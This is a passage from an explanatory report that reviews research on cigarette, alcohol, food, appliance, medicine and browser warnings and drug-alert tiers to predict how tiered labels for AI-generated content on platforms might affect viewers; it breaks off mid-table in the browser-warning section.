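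Strong and colleagues tested whether graphic warnings work simply by covering some of the branding, which might make the pack less attractive. Smokers who used blank packs without branding enjoyed their cigarettes as much as before. Only smokers with the graphic packs came to rate their cigarettes as less satisfying, by almost half a standard deviation compared with those using their usual packs. They also thought more often about quitting. But all three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests showed no difference between them in cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

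Several differences between the trials may explain why only one found an effect on behaviour. Strong and colleagues recruited only people who were not ready to quit. In Brewer and colleagues' trial, about a quarter of the smokers had tried to quit in the month before it began, and the researchers note that people interested in quitting may have been more likely to volunteer. A warning could push someone already considering quitting to try, but do little for someone who is not.

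The trials also measured different things. A smoker who stopped for one day and then started again counted as a success on the larger trial's main outcome, but would barely have affected the number of cigarettes smoked or the amount of cotinine in saliva three months later. Smokers also reported their own quit attempts, and those who guessed the purpose of the study may have overstated them.

Smokers in the San Diego trial saw the graphic warnings less often than the researchers intended. They bought the study's packs online at a discount but got about half their cigarettes elsewhere, presumably in ordinary packs. The researchers also texted everyone questions about smoking twice a day, and asked once a week how often they thought about their health and about quitting. Those questions may also have acted as a warning, which would make the groups more alike.

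The San Diego trial was also small. With about 117 people in each group, and 37% of them trying to quit, the margin of error on a difference in quit attempts would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 117) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The trial by Strong and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of six points. They estimated that the odds of quitting for 30 days were 1.1 times as high with graphic packs as with usual ones, but their data are compatible with anything from 0.32 to 3.79 times. That range includes the ratio of 1.53 for quitting for seven days from the larger trial, so the two trials are compatible with a small effect on smoking.

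The newest trial, by Goldstein and colleagues, kept the size of the warnings constant at 30% of the pack. They randomly assigned 1,029 American adults who smoked little cigars or cigarillos to see pictorial warnings, text warnings or no warnings. The two warning groups looked at a mock pack on a screen six days a week for three weeks. At the end, average intentions to quit, on a scale from 1 to 4, were 2.9 with pictures, 2.5 with text and 2.6 with no warning. About 40% of the picture group had tried to quit in the past week, compared with about 30% of each of the other groups.

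The effect of the pictorial warnings on quit attempts is uncertain. At the start, 23.6% of the picture group had recently tried to quit, against 16.3% of the no-warning group, and quit attempts did not increase significantly more in the picture group than in the no-warning group. The pictorial warnings also had newly written text, so better wording may have helped. The text warnings did no better than no warning, even though they covered nearly a third of the pack and participants saw them up to 18 times.

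### Alcohol and sugary drinks

Many drinkers do not know that alcohol can cause cancer, so a cancer warning on a bottle resembles an AI label more closely than a cigarette warning does. In *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers*, Hobin, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2020) tested a cancer warning in Whitehorse, Yukon, in northern Canada. They compared drinkers there with those in Yellowknife, in the neighbouring Northwest Territories, where shops kept their usual labels.

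The Whitehorse liquor store put new labels on almost all its bottles and cans. The labels measured 5.0 by 3.2 centimetres and were bright yellow with a red border. One carried the cancer warning, another gave the national drinking guidelines, and a third was to show how many standard drinks the container held. The researchers planned to rotate the labels for eight months and reinforce them with posters and radio advertisements.

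Staff began applying the labels on 20 November 2017, and the project stopped on 19 December (*News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry*). The Yukon government had withdrawn after pressure from representatives of Canada's alcohol producers. By then staff had applied about 47,000 cancer labels. The government let the project resume in April 2018 on condition that it drop the cancer warning, so the store used only the other two labels until the end of July. The posters and radio advertisements never appeared.

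Two months after the cancer labels stopped, drinkers in Whitehorse remembered them well. The share who mentioned cancer unprompted when asked what warnings they had seen rose by 24.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in Yellowknife. But the share who knew that alcohol can cause breast cancer rose almost equally in both cities, by 12.1 points in Whitehorse and 11.6 in Yellowknife. Hobin and colleagues conclude that the labels increased knowledge, but a gap that small is compatible with no effect.

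It isn't clear why knowledge rose in Yellowknife. News coverage of the dispute may have reached people there, or the survey may have taught them, since many people answered the same question about breast cancer more than once. One month of labels may also have been too short to produce a difference. The new, conspicuous label produced strong recall but no measurable advantage in knowledge.

*Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review, reports a separate analysis by Zhao and colleagues, who found that alcohol sales per person in Whitehorse fell by 6.31% during the project. Sales of labelled products fell by 6.59%, while sales of unlabelled ones rose by 6.91%. If the overall fall is a weighted average of these two changes, unlabelled products made up only about 2% of sales, so few drinkers can have switched to them. The fall is hard to attribute to the cancer warning because that warning was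 put on new stock for only one month, while the other labels were used for longer. Like the pictorial warnings on cigarettes, the labels may have changed behaviour by reminding people of a risk rather than informing them of it.

Other evidence on alcohol warnings is less encouraging. The reviews summarised in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (2025) found little association between warning labels and drinking, although labels sometimes changed people's intentions. Hammond suggests that alcohol warnings have had less effect than cigarette warnings because they are usually smaller, less well placed and without pictures. The Yukon labels were much more conspicuous than ordinary alcohol warnings, so results for one may not apply to the other.

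Researchers can observe purchases of sugary drinks without waiting weeks for a result, and in the experiments that Grummon and Hall pooled, warnings reduced those purchases slightly. *The impact of pictorial health warnings on purchases of sugary drinks* (Hall, Grummon and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a mock shop, where pictorial warnings made parents less likely to buy a sugary drink for their child. The trial compared the pictures with no warning, so it doesn't show whether pictures work better than words. Results from virtual shops are mixed. *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior*, a 2024 review of studies of young adults, includes some experiments in which warnings led people to choose healthier products and others in which they did not.

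### Position

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty guidelines recommend putting warnings at the top of the pack. When South Korea was preparing its pictorial warnings, groups sympathetic to the tobacco industry argued for the bottom, saying there was too little evidence that the top worked better. Hwang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in visual fixation duration*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 30 smokers and 24 non-smokers. Participants saw six packs for three seconds each. The warning covered half of every pack and appeared at the top, middle or bottom.

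In Hwang and colleagues' study, people looked at the warning for an average of 1.55 seconds at the top, 1.57 in the middle and 1.21 at the bottom. Moving it up from the bottom added about a third of a second, or roughly 30%. The gain was significant among smokers but not among non-smokers, although the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance. It was also significant for a picture of ageing skin but not for one about toxic ingredients. The researchers did not measure understanding or behaviour.

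A badly placed warning can also end up covered. Hwang and colleagues cite a survey of shops in Seoul in which price tags and product names hid the text warnings at the bottom of cigarette packs. Captions and buttons could similarly cover an AI label at the bottom of a video on a phone.

The top is not always the best place for a disclosure, though. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) studied native advertising, which is paid content designed to look like the articles around it. In their first experiment, as described in Brandknew's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*, people read an ordinary online story and one of 12 versions of an advertisement with different disclosures. More people recognised the advertisement as advertising when the disclosure was in the middle or at the bottom, or used the word "advertising" or "sponsored".

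Their second experiment measured where readers looked, and differences in visual attention helped explain the effect of position. Readers of an article probably go straight to the headline and text, so they can skip a notice above the story but run into one partway through. People looking at a cigarette pack have no text to follow and may start near the top. The best position therefore depends on what people are doing, so designers of AI labels would need to test news articles, vertical videos and full-screen videos separately.

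In the disclosure experiments, a better position helped some readers recognise advertising they would otherwise have missed, and people who recognised it generally thought less of the brand and the publisher. The effect on opinion is encouraging for AI labels, which also disclose where content comes from, but it gives publishers a reason to prefer less visible positions.

*Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting*, a 2026 trial protocol, describes a larger test of position for alcohol warnings. Supermarket customers in Barcelona would receive bottles with either a cancer warning or a message about responsible drinking, on the front or the back. Because the trial varies message and position separately, it could show whether a better position affects knowledge or drinking as well as attention.

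### What this predicts for AI labels

If a platform uses the same "AI-generated" tag in every tier but makes it larger or moves it to a more visible place for riskier posts, more people should notice the tag on those posts. The biggest gain will probably come from moving a label out of a place where few people look, as YouTube does when it puts a label on a Short itself instead of in the description. Enlarging a label that most people already see should achieve less.

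The larger tag would contain no more information than the smaller one, so viewers would have to infer any extra meaning. The tobacco research suggests they would infer greater risk, whatever the platform meant by the tiers.

Differences in behaviour between the tiers would probably be small. The clearest effect on smoking came from warnings that were made larger, better placed, reworded and illustrated with frightening pictures all at once. A larger "AI-generated" tag on the mayor's video would include nothing comparable to a picture of a diseased lung. In the cigarillo trial, a text warning covering 30% of the pack worked no better than no warning.

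Comparing AI labels with cigarette warnings could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the labels' effect. Participants in the trial by Brewer and colleagues smoked almost nine cigarettes a day, and their packs carried the warnings for about 85% of the trial, so they had roughly 200 occasions to see them in four weeks. Someone may watch the mayor's video only once, for a few seconds. They will see AI labels on many other posts, but from those they can learn only what the label means in general, not that this announcement is false. But smokers have to overcome an addiction to quit, while a viewer can avoid spreading a false video by doing nothing, so a weak prompt could have more effect on sharing than on smoking.

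Cigarette warnings also serve a different purpose from tiers. Every pack is dangerous, and none of these trials used larger warnings to mark the more dangerous brands. The trials show what happens when a larger warning replaces a smaller one on the same product, but not whether people can use the size of a label to tell a more dangerous product from a safer one, as a platform would ask its users to do.

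## Does a graded scale tell people more than a single flag?

Cigarette trials could not show whether people use labels to tell a more dangerous product from a safer one. Food labels are a better test because they are meant to help shoppers choose between products. Some countries' labels grade each product on a scale, while others' flag only products that exceed a limit. In general, scales are better at helping people rank products, and flags are better at discouraging them from choosing the worst ones. But a large trial in French supermarkets found that scales changed purchases far less than experiments had suggested, and the best evidence for flags comes from Chile, which restricted advertising and school sales at the same time.

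### One cereal, four labels

Britain's traffic-light label gives a product separate red, amber or green ratings for fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt. France's Nutri-Score gives it one overall grade, from A (dark green) to E (dark orange). Chile requires a black "high in" octagon for each of calories, sugars, sodium and saturated fat that exceeds a legal limit, so a product can have from zero to four octagons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a box that rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as "Low", "Med" or "High".

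A hypothetical breakfast cereal has 382 kilocalories (1,600 kilojoules) per 100 grams, with 6 grams of fat (1.4 saturated), 17 grams of sugars (all added), 200 milligrams of sodium, 6 grams of fibre and 8.5 grams of protein.

Nutri-Score starts from a points system that the British Food Standards Agency developed. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, explain that a food gains up to 10 points each for energy, sugars, saturated fat and sodium. It loses up to 5 each for fibre, for protein, and for fruit, vegetables and nuts combined. Totals run from −15 (best) to 40 (worst).

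| Component of the cereal | Amount per 100 g | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,600 kJ | 4 |
| Sugars | 17 g | 3 |
| Saturated fat | 1.4 g | 1 |
| Sodium | 200 mg | 2 |
| Fibre | 6 g | −5 |
| Protein | 8.5 g | −5 |
| Fruit, vegetables and nuts | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0** |

Under the original version of Nutri-Score, since revised, a solid food with −1 points or fewer gets an A, and one with 0 to 2 gets a B. The cereal therefore gets a light green B.

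Chile compares each quantity with its own limit and gives no credit for fibre or protein. *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law* (Kanter, Reyes and colleagues, 2018) lists the limits for solid foods. In 2016 they were 350 kilocalories and 22.5 grams of sugars per 100 grams, so the cereal would have had one octagon, for calories. Under the final limits, from 2019, of 275 kilocalories and 10 grams, it would get a second octagon, for sugars.

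The American box rates a serving instead of 100 grams. The FDA's proposed rule, *Food Labeling: Front of Package Nutrition Information* (2025), counts 5% or less of the daily value as Low and 20% or more as High. A 40-gram serving of the cereal has 6.8 grams of added sugar, about 14% of the daily value of 50 grams.

| Scheme | What a shopper would see on the cereal |
|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | B, in light green |
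| British traffic lights | Amber for fat, sugars and salt; green for saturated fat |
| Proposed US box | Med for added sugars; Low for saturated fat and sodium |
| Chile, final limits | Two black octagons, for calories and sugars |

The same cereal looks fairly healthy in France and doubly bad in Chile because the schemes measure different things. If the manufacturer switched to refined flour and the fibre fell to 1 gram, the cereal's Nutri-Score would drop to C, but the other three labels would stay the same.

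A single grade also hides trade-offs. A shopper who sees a B cannot tell that the food's fibre made up for its sugar. This problem would be worse for an AI label that combined the amount of AI with the potential for harm. A speech in which AI changed one crucial word could get a middling grade because the rest is authentic.

### Ranking products

The FDA tested several label designs in an online experiment with 9,200 American adults. Each participant saw three nutrient profiles in the same design and picked the healthiest and the least healthy. Among those who saw the proposed box, which shows percentages as well as words, 95% identified the healthiest profile and 92% the least healthy. People who saw a "High In" flag did worst, took longer and were more likely to open the full nutrition table, although few people in any group opened it.

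This result partly reflects the task. Products with medium and low sodium both lack a "High In" flag for sodium, so people cannot use the flag to rank them, however well they understand it.

In El Salvador, flags did better than a graded scale. *Effects of front-of-package nutrition labelling systems on objective understanding and purchase intention* (2025) reports a trial in which 1,204 people saw mock products with octagons, traffic lights, numerical daily amounts or no label. The odds of identifying the least harmful product were 3.8 times as high with octagons as with no label, and octagons also outperformed traffic lights. Design may explain some of the difference from the American result. The FDA's flag listed everything in one white box, whereas the black octagons are separate and conspicuous, and people can use the number of them as a rough scale.

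Song, Brown and colleagues (2021) made a wider comparison in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, using network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between labels with indirect ones. If one study compares label X with no label and another compares label Y with no label, the method estimates how X would do against Y. They reviewed 156 studies and included 134 in the calculations. With Nutri-Score, the odds of ranking products correctly were 4.5 times as high as in a control group. They were 2.9 times as high with traffic lights and 2.6 times as high with "high in" warnings.

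However, people found the warnings easiest to understand. They thought traffic lights gave enough information but found them confusing. Several ratings on one product tell a careful reader more than a single grade, but the reader has to combine them. FDA focus groups had similar trouble interpreting red on a traffic-light label that covered both nutrients to limit and nutrients to seek out, where it could mean too much sodium or too little fibre.

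Dubois and colleagues saw this in French supermarkets, where they tested four labels in 2016. They asked shoppers to rank three products by nutritional quality, before the labels were introduced and again while they were in place. Random guessing would give the right order about 17% of the time.

| Label | Design | Correct before | Correct during | Change relative to control shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
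| Nutri-Score | One grade, shown on the full A to E scale | 56% | 89% | +36 points |
| SENS | One of four coloured triangles, shown alone | 65% | 79% | +18 points |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Traffic lights for each nutrient | 61% | 28% | −30 points |
| Nutri-Repère | Blue bars for each nutrient | 61% | 21% | −37 points |
| Control shops | No new label | 55% | 52% | |

Traffic lights seem to do harm in this study but help in the meta-analysis, probably because they were compared with different things. Before the new labels appeared in this study, interviewers invited shoppers to use the nutrition table on the back of the pack. Most studies in the meta-analysis compared traffic lights with no label. Traffic lights may therefore be better than no label but worse than a full table for someone willing to read it.

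Nutri-Score's gain was twice that of SENS, the other label with a single rating. Nutri-Score highlights the product's grade among all five letters, so a shopper who sees a B knows that one grade is better and three are worse. SENS shows only the product's own triangle, so the shopper has to remember or look up where blue comes among green, blue, orange and purple. This is the best evidence here for showing the whole scale, but it is not conclusive, because Nutri-Score also has letters, more familiar colours and an extra level. Dubois and colleagues note that they could not separate the effects of these features.

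### From ranking to buying

The survey was a small part of the French trial. Dubois and colleagues randomly chose 40 supermarkets to each receive one of the four labels and 20 to serve as controls. Staff stuck 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products, including pizzas, pastries, bread and tinned meals. The researchers analysed about 1.7 million purchases made during six weeks of the trial and the same weeks of the previous year.

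Nutri-Score did best. It raised purchases of products in the healthiest third of their category by 14% but did not measurably reduce purchases of the least healthy third. The average basket of labelled food improved by 0.142 points on the nutrition scale, or 2.5% (Cohen's d = 0.02), which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In an earlier laboratory study, shoppers chose from a catalogue with the same four labels, and Nutri-Score improved their baskets by 2.65 points. On average, the four labels' effects were 17 times smaller in supermarkets than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, every product had a label, and participants knew researchers were watching and had seen the same catalogue without labels a few minutes before. In the supermarkets, fewer than half of shoppers noticed even Nutri-Score, and manufacturers could refuse to take part.

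The worst grades had no measurable effect, which is a particular concern for a platform that grades posts by harm. Most shoppers in the Nutri-Score shops could rank products correctly when asked, so confusion doesn't explain why they kept buying the unhealthy ones. Perhaps people who want a croissant already know it's unhealthy. Viewers are less likely to already know that a realistic video is false, so a strong grade could affect them more.

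The label had the most effect on fresh prepared foods, where nutritional quality varied most, and little effect on bread, where it varied least. This pattern is tentative because there were only four food categories, but it makes sense, since a grade is useful when the alternatives differ.

Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, compared scales and flags more directly. They gave 5,636 American adults a $35 budget in a simulated online shop with about 5,300 products. One group saw a "spectrum" label, which rated every product from one star (poor) to five stars (best). Other groups saw boxes resembling the FDA's, "High In" flags, or stars on healthier products only, which some American shops already use. Two more groups saw those healthier-product stars combined with the box or the flags.

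People shown positive stars chose baskets averaging 58.5 on a health scale from 0 to 100. The spectrum label raised this by 2.4 points, an effect size of about d = 0.29, calculated from the reported margins of error. The nutrition box had no effect (−0.04 points). Its three ratings could conflict, so shoppers had to decide how to judge a product that was low in sodium but high in sugar. The researchers left out the FDA's percentages and added traffic-light colours, so they did not test exactly the proposed label. Even so, a label that nearly everyone can use to rank products in a test may not lead them to buy healthier ones.

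"High In" flags did not significantly improve the overall basket either, but they reduced the number of products high in at least one of the three nutrients by 0.39 per basket, compared with 0.43 for the spectrum label. The flags therefore served their narrow purpose, and the spectrum label did so about as well while also improving the rest of the basket. Participants neither paid for the food nor received it, so the supermarket trial is a reason not to expect effects this large in practice.

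Song and colleagues similarly found that different labels worked better for different purposes. "High in" warnings were better than traffic lights at discouraging unhealthy purchases, and Nutri-Score was better than warnings at encouraging healthy ones. Warnings made unhealthy products seem 22% less healthy, compared with 8% for traffic lights.

But these comparisons are shaky. "High in" warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, and Nutri-Score supposedly beat them by a factor of 1.51. Together, the figures imply that Nutri-Score should multiply the odds by about

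3.61 × 1.51 ≈ 5.5

Yet the review does not list Nutri-Score among the labels that significantly increased healthy choices. Song and colleagues also report that direct and indirect comparisons sometimes disagreed, that 95% of the studies took place in laboratories, and that 69% had a high risk of bias.

A scale can also encourage people to buy more. In *Labels Affect Food Choices, but in What Ways?*, an experiment published in 2022, participants who saw labels chose about seven more products than those who did not. Most of the extra products were healthy, but participants' selections contained 1,732 more kilocalories in total. A reassuring grade on low-risk AI posts could make people more willing to share them.

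### What happened in Chile

Chile's food labeling law took effect in 2016. *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising* (Taillie, Reyes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first national law to combine warning labels, limits on marketing to children and a ban on selling the affected products in schools. After the first phase, households bought 3.5% fewer calories and 10.2% less sugar overall, according to an evaluation used in the Canadian study *Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing front-of-pack nutrition labeling*.

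In *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024) followed 2,844 urban households until June 2019, three years after the law began. They compared actual purchases with a projection of the trend from before the law. In the second phase, from July 2018, households bought 36.8% less sugar and 23% fewer calories from "high in" products than projected. They bought more of the products that fell below the limits.

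These changes are far larger than those Nutri-Score produced in France, but they cannot be attributed to the labels alone. In July 2018 Chile also made the limits stricter and banned daytime television advertisements for "high in" products. Taillie and colleagues cite a 63% fall in television advertising for these products. The study had no comparison country, and some results changed when the researchers used a shorter period to estimate the earlier trend.

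Manufacturers changed their recipes too. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* found that the share of products exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the first phase. A household that kept buying the same biscuits after the maker cut the sugar could appear to have stopped buying a "high in" product. A flag's sharp cut-off gives manufacturers a clear target, and flags may have improved diets partly through these recipe changes.

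Chile's results show that a flag can be part of a policy that works for several years, but not whether a scale would have done as well. An AI flag could likewise have more effect if it came with other measures, such as limits on recommending or advertising flagged posts.

### The American box and a possible "ultra-processed" label

The FDA proposed its Low, Med and High box in January 2025. That December, it expected to finish the rule in spring 2026 (Food Engineering, *FDA Could Finalize Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Rule in Spring 2026*, 2025), but it has not done so. The former FDA official Susan Mayne describes the box as still only a proposal in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (3 December 2026) and argues that finalising it should be a top priority.

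Attention has moved to ultra-processed food, which is roughly food containing industrial ingredients that people seldom use at home. In June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, said a federal definition could lead to major changes in front-of-pack labels (Crawford, *Kennedy signals new course for food labels*, 2026). The government has now published a draft definition for research purposes but has not committed to a label.

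An "ultra-processed" label would be a binary flag about how a product was made, much like "AI-generated". Mayne objects that it would cover some yogurts and wholegrain breads, which studies link to a lower risk of chronic disease. The government states that its definition is not a judgment about whether the foods are harmful. Shoppers would probably still read the flag as a warning, as viewers do with labels that mention only AI.

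### How the EU energy label ran out of room

A scale that works at first can fail as the products change. The EU's energy label for household appliances originally ran from A to G. As manufacturers made their appliances more efficient, many models reached A, so the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. From 2012, efficiency rules kept nearly all new fridges rated below A+ out of the shops, so a grade that sounds excellent became the worst one most shoppers could find.

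Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) tested the longer scale in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* by asking German consumers to choose between televisions with different prices and energy ratings. Efficiency mattered less relative to price when the label used the new plus grades than when it used A to G. The difference between A and A+++ presumably seems smaller than the difference between A and D, even if the appliances differ by just as much. Shoppers may think anything with an A is good enough.

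In March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. An A+++ fridge could become a C with no change in its efficiency. The rules aim to keep the A grade empty when a new scale starts, which leaves room for more efficient products. The EU must consider another rescaling when 30% of the units sold reach A, or 50% reach A or B.

Most posts would probably end up in one tier of an AI scale in the same way. If most cameras and editing programs come to use AI, an "AI-assisted" tier will apply to nearly everything and won't help people choose. Platforms could add stronger labels above it, as the EU did, or move the boundaries between tiers, which would make old and new labels mean different things. A platform can relabel old posts more easily than a shop can relabel fridges, but screenshots and copies would keep the old label.

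### Words as grades

Most AI tiers use words, and people agree less about the order of words than about the order of letters in the alphabet. The American signal words DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION show one reason. DANGER means a hazard will kill or seriously injure people who fail to avoid it, WARNING means it could do so, and CAUTION means it could cause a minor or moderate injury. DANGER and WARNING therefore differ in probability, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in severity. This isn't clear from the words themselves, so readers understandably have trouble telling WARNING from CAUTION.

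The frequency words in European medicine leaflets describe only probability, yet readers still misjudge them. A "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one between 0.01% and 0.1%. Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2002), in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, found that people thought a "common" side effect would occur in about 45% of patients.

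In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) described the risk of a medicine's side effects to heart patients in either words or numbers. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who saw a number. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the average estimates were 18% and 2%.

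The patients who read the words ranked the side effects in the right order but underestimated the difference in frequency. A common side effect is by definition at least ten times as frequent as a rare one, but they thought it less than twice as likely. Viewers might misread a word-based AI scale in the same way, understanding that "possible" is a weaker label than "confirmed" but still treating the two almost alike.

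The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, also assigns fixed probability ranges to words. "Very likely" means above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood these terms (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meaning.

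In an earlier experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, participants misread the panel's terms for uncertainty even when they could consult its table of definitions. They understood the terms better when the sentences also gave numbers. A help page that defines "suspected AI" would probably do little for people who see only the label.

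Adding a number does not completely cancel the effect of a word, though. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) found that people thought side effects more likely when leaflets gave both a word and a number than when they gave the number alone. For AI labels, a detector's score of 70% does not necessarily mean that 70% of posts with that score are AI-generated, so a platform would have to check this before publishing the figure. Hedges written by AI models raise similar problems, which a later section covers.

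### How many levels should an AI label have?

None of these studies varied only the number of levels. Three levels worked in the FDA's experiment and five worked in French shops, but in both cases the words, letters or colours made the order obvious. Four signal words seem to be too many for readers to tell apart. An AI scheme that relies on wording should probably have two or three levels, unless tests show that people can put the labels in order without an explanation. The EU's three icons might well fail such a test.

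Showing the whole scale probably matters more for AI labels than for food labels. A shopper can compare a product graded B with one graded D beside it on the shelf, but someone scrolling through a feed sees one post at a time and may not know that a stronger label exists. A three-segment strip with one segment highlighted would solve this if people could still read it on a phone. It would work best if every post had a grade, which would require platforms to grade human-made posts as well.

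A scale is most useful to people comparing several items on one quality, such as a picture editor who wants the photograph with the least AI alteration. Viewers of the mayor's video about the tap water have to decide whether to believe and forward a single announcement. A conspicuous flag stating that the mayor never made the announcement would help them more than a grade of D. It would also require the platform to defend one boundary instead of several.

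The disadvantage of a single flag is that it gives no information about anything below the boundary. In Chile, a cereal with 10.1 grams of sugar per 100 grams gets an octagon for sugars, and one with 9.9 grams doesn't. Platforms could reduce this problem by using separate flags for separate problems, such as an altered voice and an invented event, so that the worst posts would carry more than one. The octagons suggest that people can cope with several flags if each one means something bad. The French traffic lights suggest that people cope less well when they have to weigh good ratings against bad ones.

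## Do people heed the strongest warning more when the others are quieter?

A platform can't put a full-screen notice on every AI-made post, so with tiered prominence it gives most of them a faint label and interrupts viewers only for the worst, hoping that people will keep heeding a rare interruption. Research on drug alerts and browser warnings partly supports this approach, since people heed warnings that interrupt them far more often than warnings that don't. There is much less evidence that making the lesser warnings quieter leads people to heed the strongest one more. People do seem to heed a strong warning less when it looks like a minor one or is often wrong.

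### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software checks each drug a doctor orders against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if the combination could be dangerous. Doctors see so many of these alerts that they override most of them, so some hospitals sort alerts into tiers and interrupt doctors only for the more serious ones. The idea appeals to clinicians. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews with hospital staff, proposes judging alerts partly by whether they interrupt in proportion to how critical the problem is.

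*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American academic hospitals for one year starting in February 2004. Both used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently depending on their severity.

| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
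| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used a "hard stop" for its most severe alerts, so doctors could not continue with the order, and the 100% doesn't show that the alerts persuaded anyone. These alerts were also far too rare to explain the overall gap. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) puts them at 0.2% of the total, which would be about 64 alerts at the tiered hospital.

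The result for moderately severe alerts is more interesting, because doctors at the tiered hospital had to respond to them but could still override them. Whether it supports the bet depends on what doctors at the untiered hospital saw, and accounts differ. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the untiered hospital did not interrupt its doctors. If so, the comparison shows only that interrupting doctors works better than not interrupting them. But *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital were less tired of alerts because fewer alerts interrupted them. That explanation makes sense only if the untiered hospital interrupted its doctors more often.

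Even without this confusion, a comparison of two hospitals can't separate the effect of the tiers from the effects of other differences, such as the doctors, the patients, the software layout and how closely pharmacists followed up. Paterno and colleagues also had no figures from the tiered hospital before it introduced tiers.

A change at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore came closer to a direct test of this question. In January 2014, the hospital switched off its drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. Until then, both kinds had interrupted doctors in the same way, and doctors had to open a details screen to see how severe an interaction was. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change.

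Among orders that triggered a single alert, doctors accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change (398 of 19,217) and 3.9% afterwards (175 of 4,461). The rate nearly doubled, but perhaps only because the mix of alerts had changed. Suppose that 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and that doctors accepted 175 of those, just as they did later. They would then have accepted

(398 − 175) ÷ (19,217 − 4,461) ≈ 1.5%

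of the intermediate alerts, which is quite plausible. The figures are therefore compatible with no change at all in how doctors treated severe alerts, as the researchers acknowledge.

The hospital did not change its rules for alerts about duplicate prescriptions or allergies. Doctors accepted 7.7% of duplicate alerts in both periods, while their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Removing about three-quarters of the interaction alerts did not make doctors more attentive to the rest. However, five months may have been too short to break old habits, and some of the doctors also worked at another Johns Hopkins hospital.

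*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a single eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai during 2024. The software had three alert levels. Doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning required them to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and a mandatory alert required them to revise it. The system stopped 0.99% of flagged prescriptions at the reminder level, 54.2% at the warning level and 96.91% at the mandatory level.

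These tiers differ in how visible they are, what doctors must do in response, and which kinds of error they cover. The dose of one nasal spray was the problem in 37% of the prescriptions that the system stopped. Having to give a reason probably changed what doctors prescribed. But the study can't show that making the reminders easy to ignore led doctors to take warnings more seriously.

Doctors often override alerts even when they are labeled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of these alerts, and the software raised false alarms partly because it did not account for details about individual patients. The review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found that override rates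 were high and varied between studies, and that whether an override was appropriate depended largely on the type of alert.

The strongest warning can itself do harm if doctors cannot easily override it. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes a randomised trial in which a nearly hard stop was very effective at changing prescriptions but delayed treatment for four patients who needed the drugs immediately. A full-screen notice wrongly placed on a genuine announcement about unsafe tap water could do similar harm.

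### Browser warnings

Internet Explorer 7 had two tiers of warnings for phishing sites, which imitate trusted sites to steal personal information. Much like China's AI labels, the tiers reflected different levels of certainty. The browser blocked any site on a list of confirmed phishing sites and showed a full-screen warning. For sites that were only suspicious, it showed a small pop-up that offered no advice or choices.

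Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested both tiers, along with Firefox's interruptive warning. They asked 60 people to buy cheap items online and then sent them fake Amazon or eBay emails.

| Warning | Participants | Entered personal information on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
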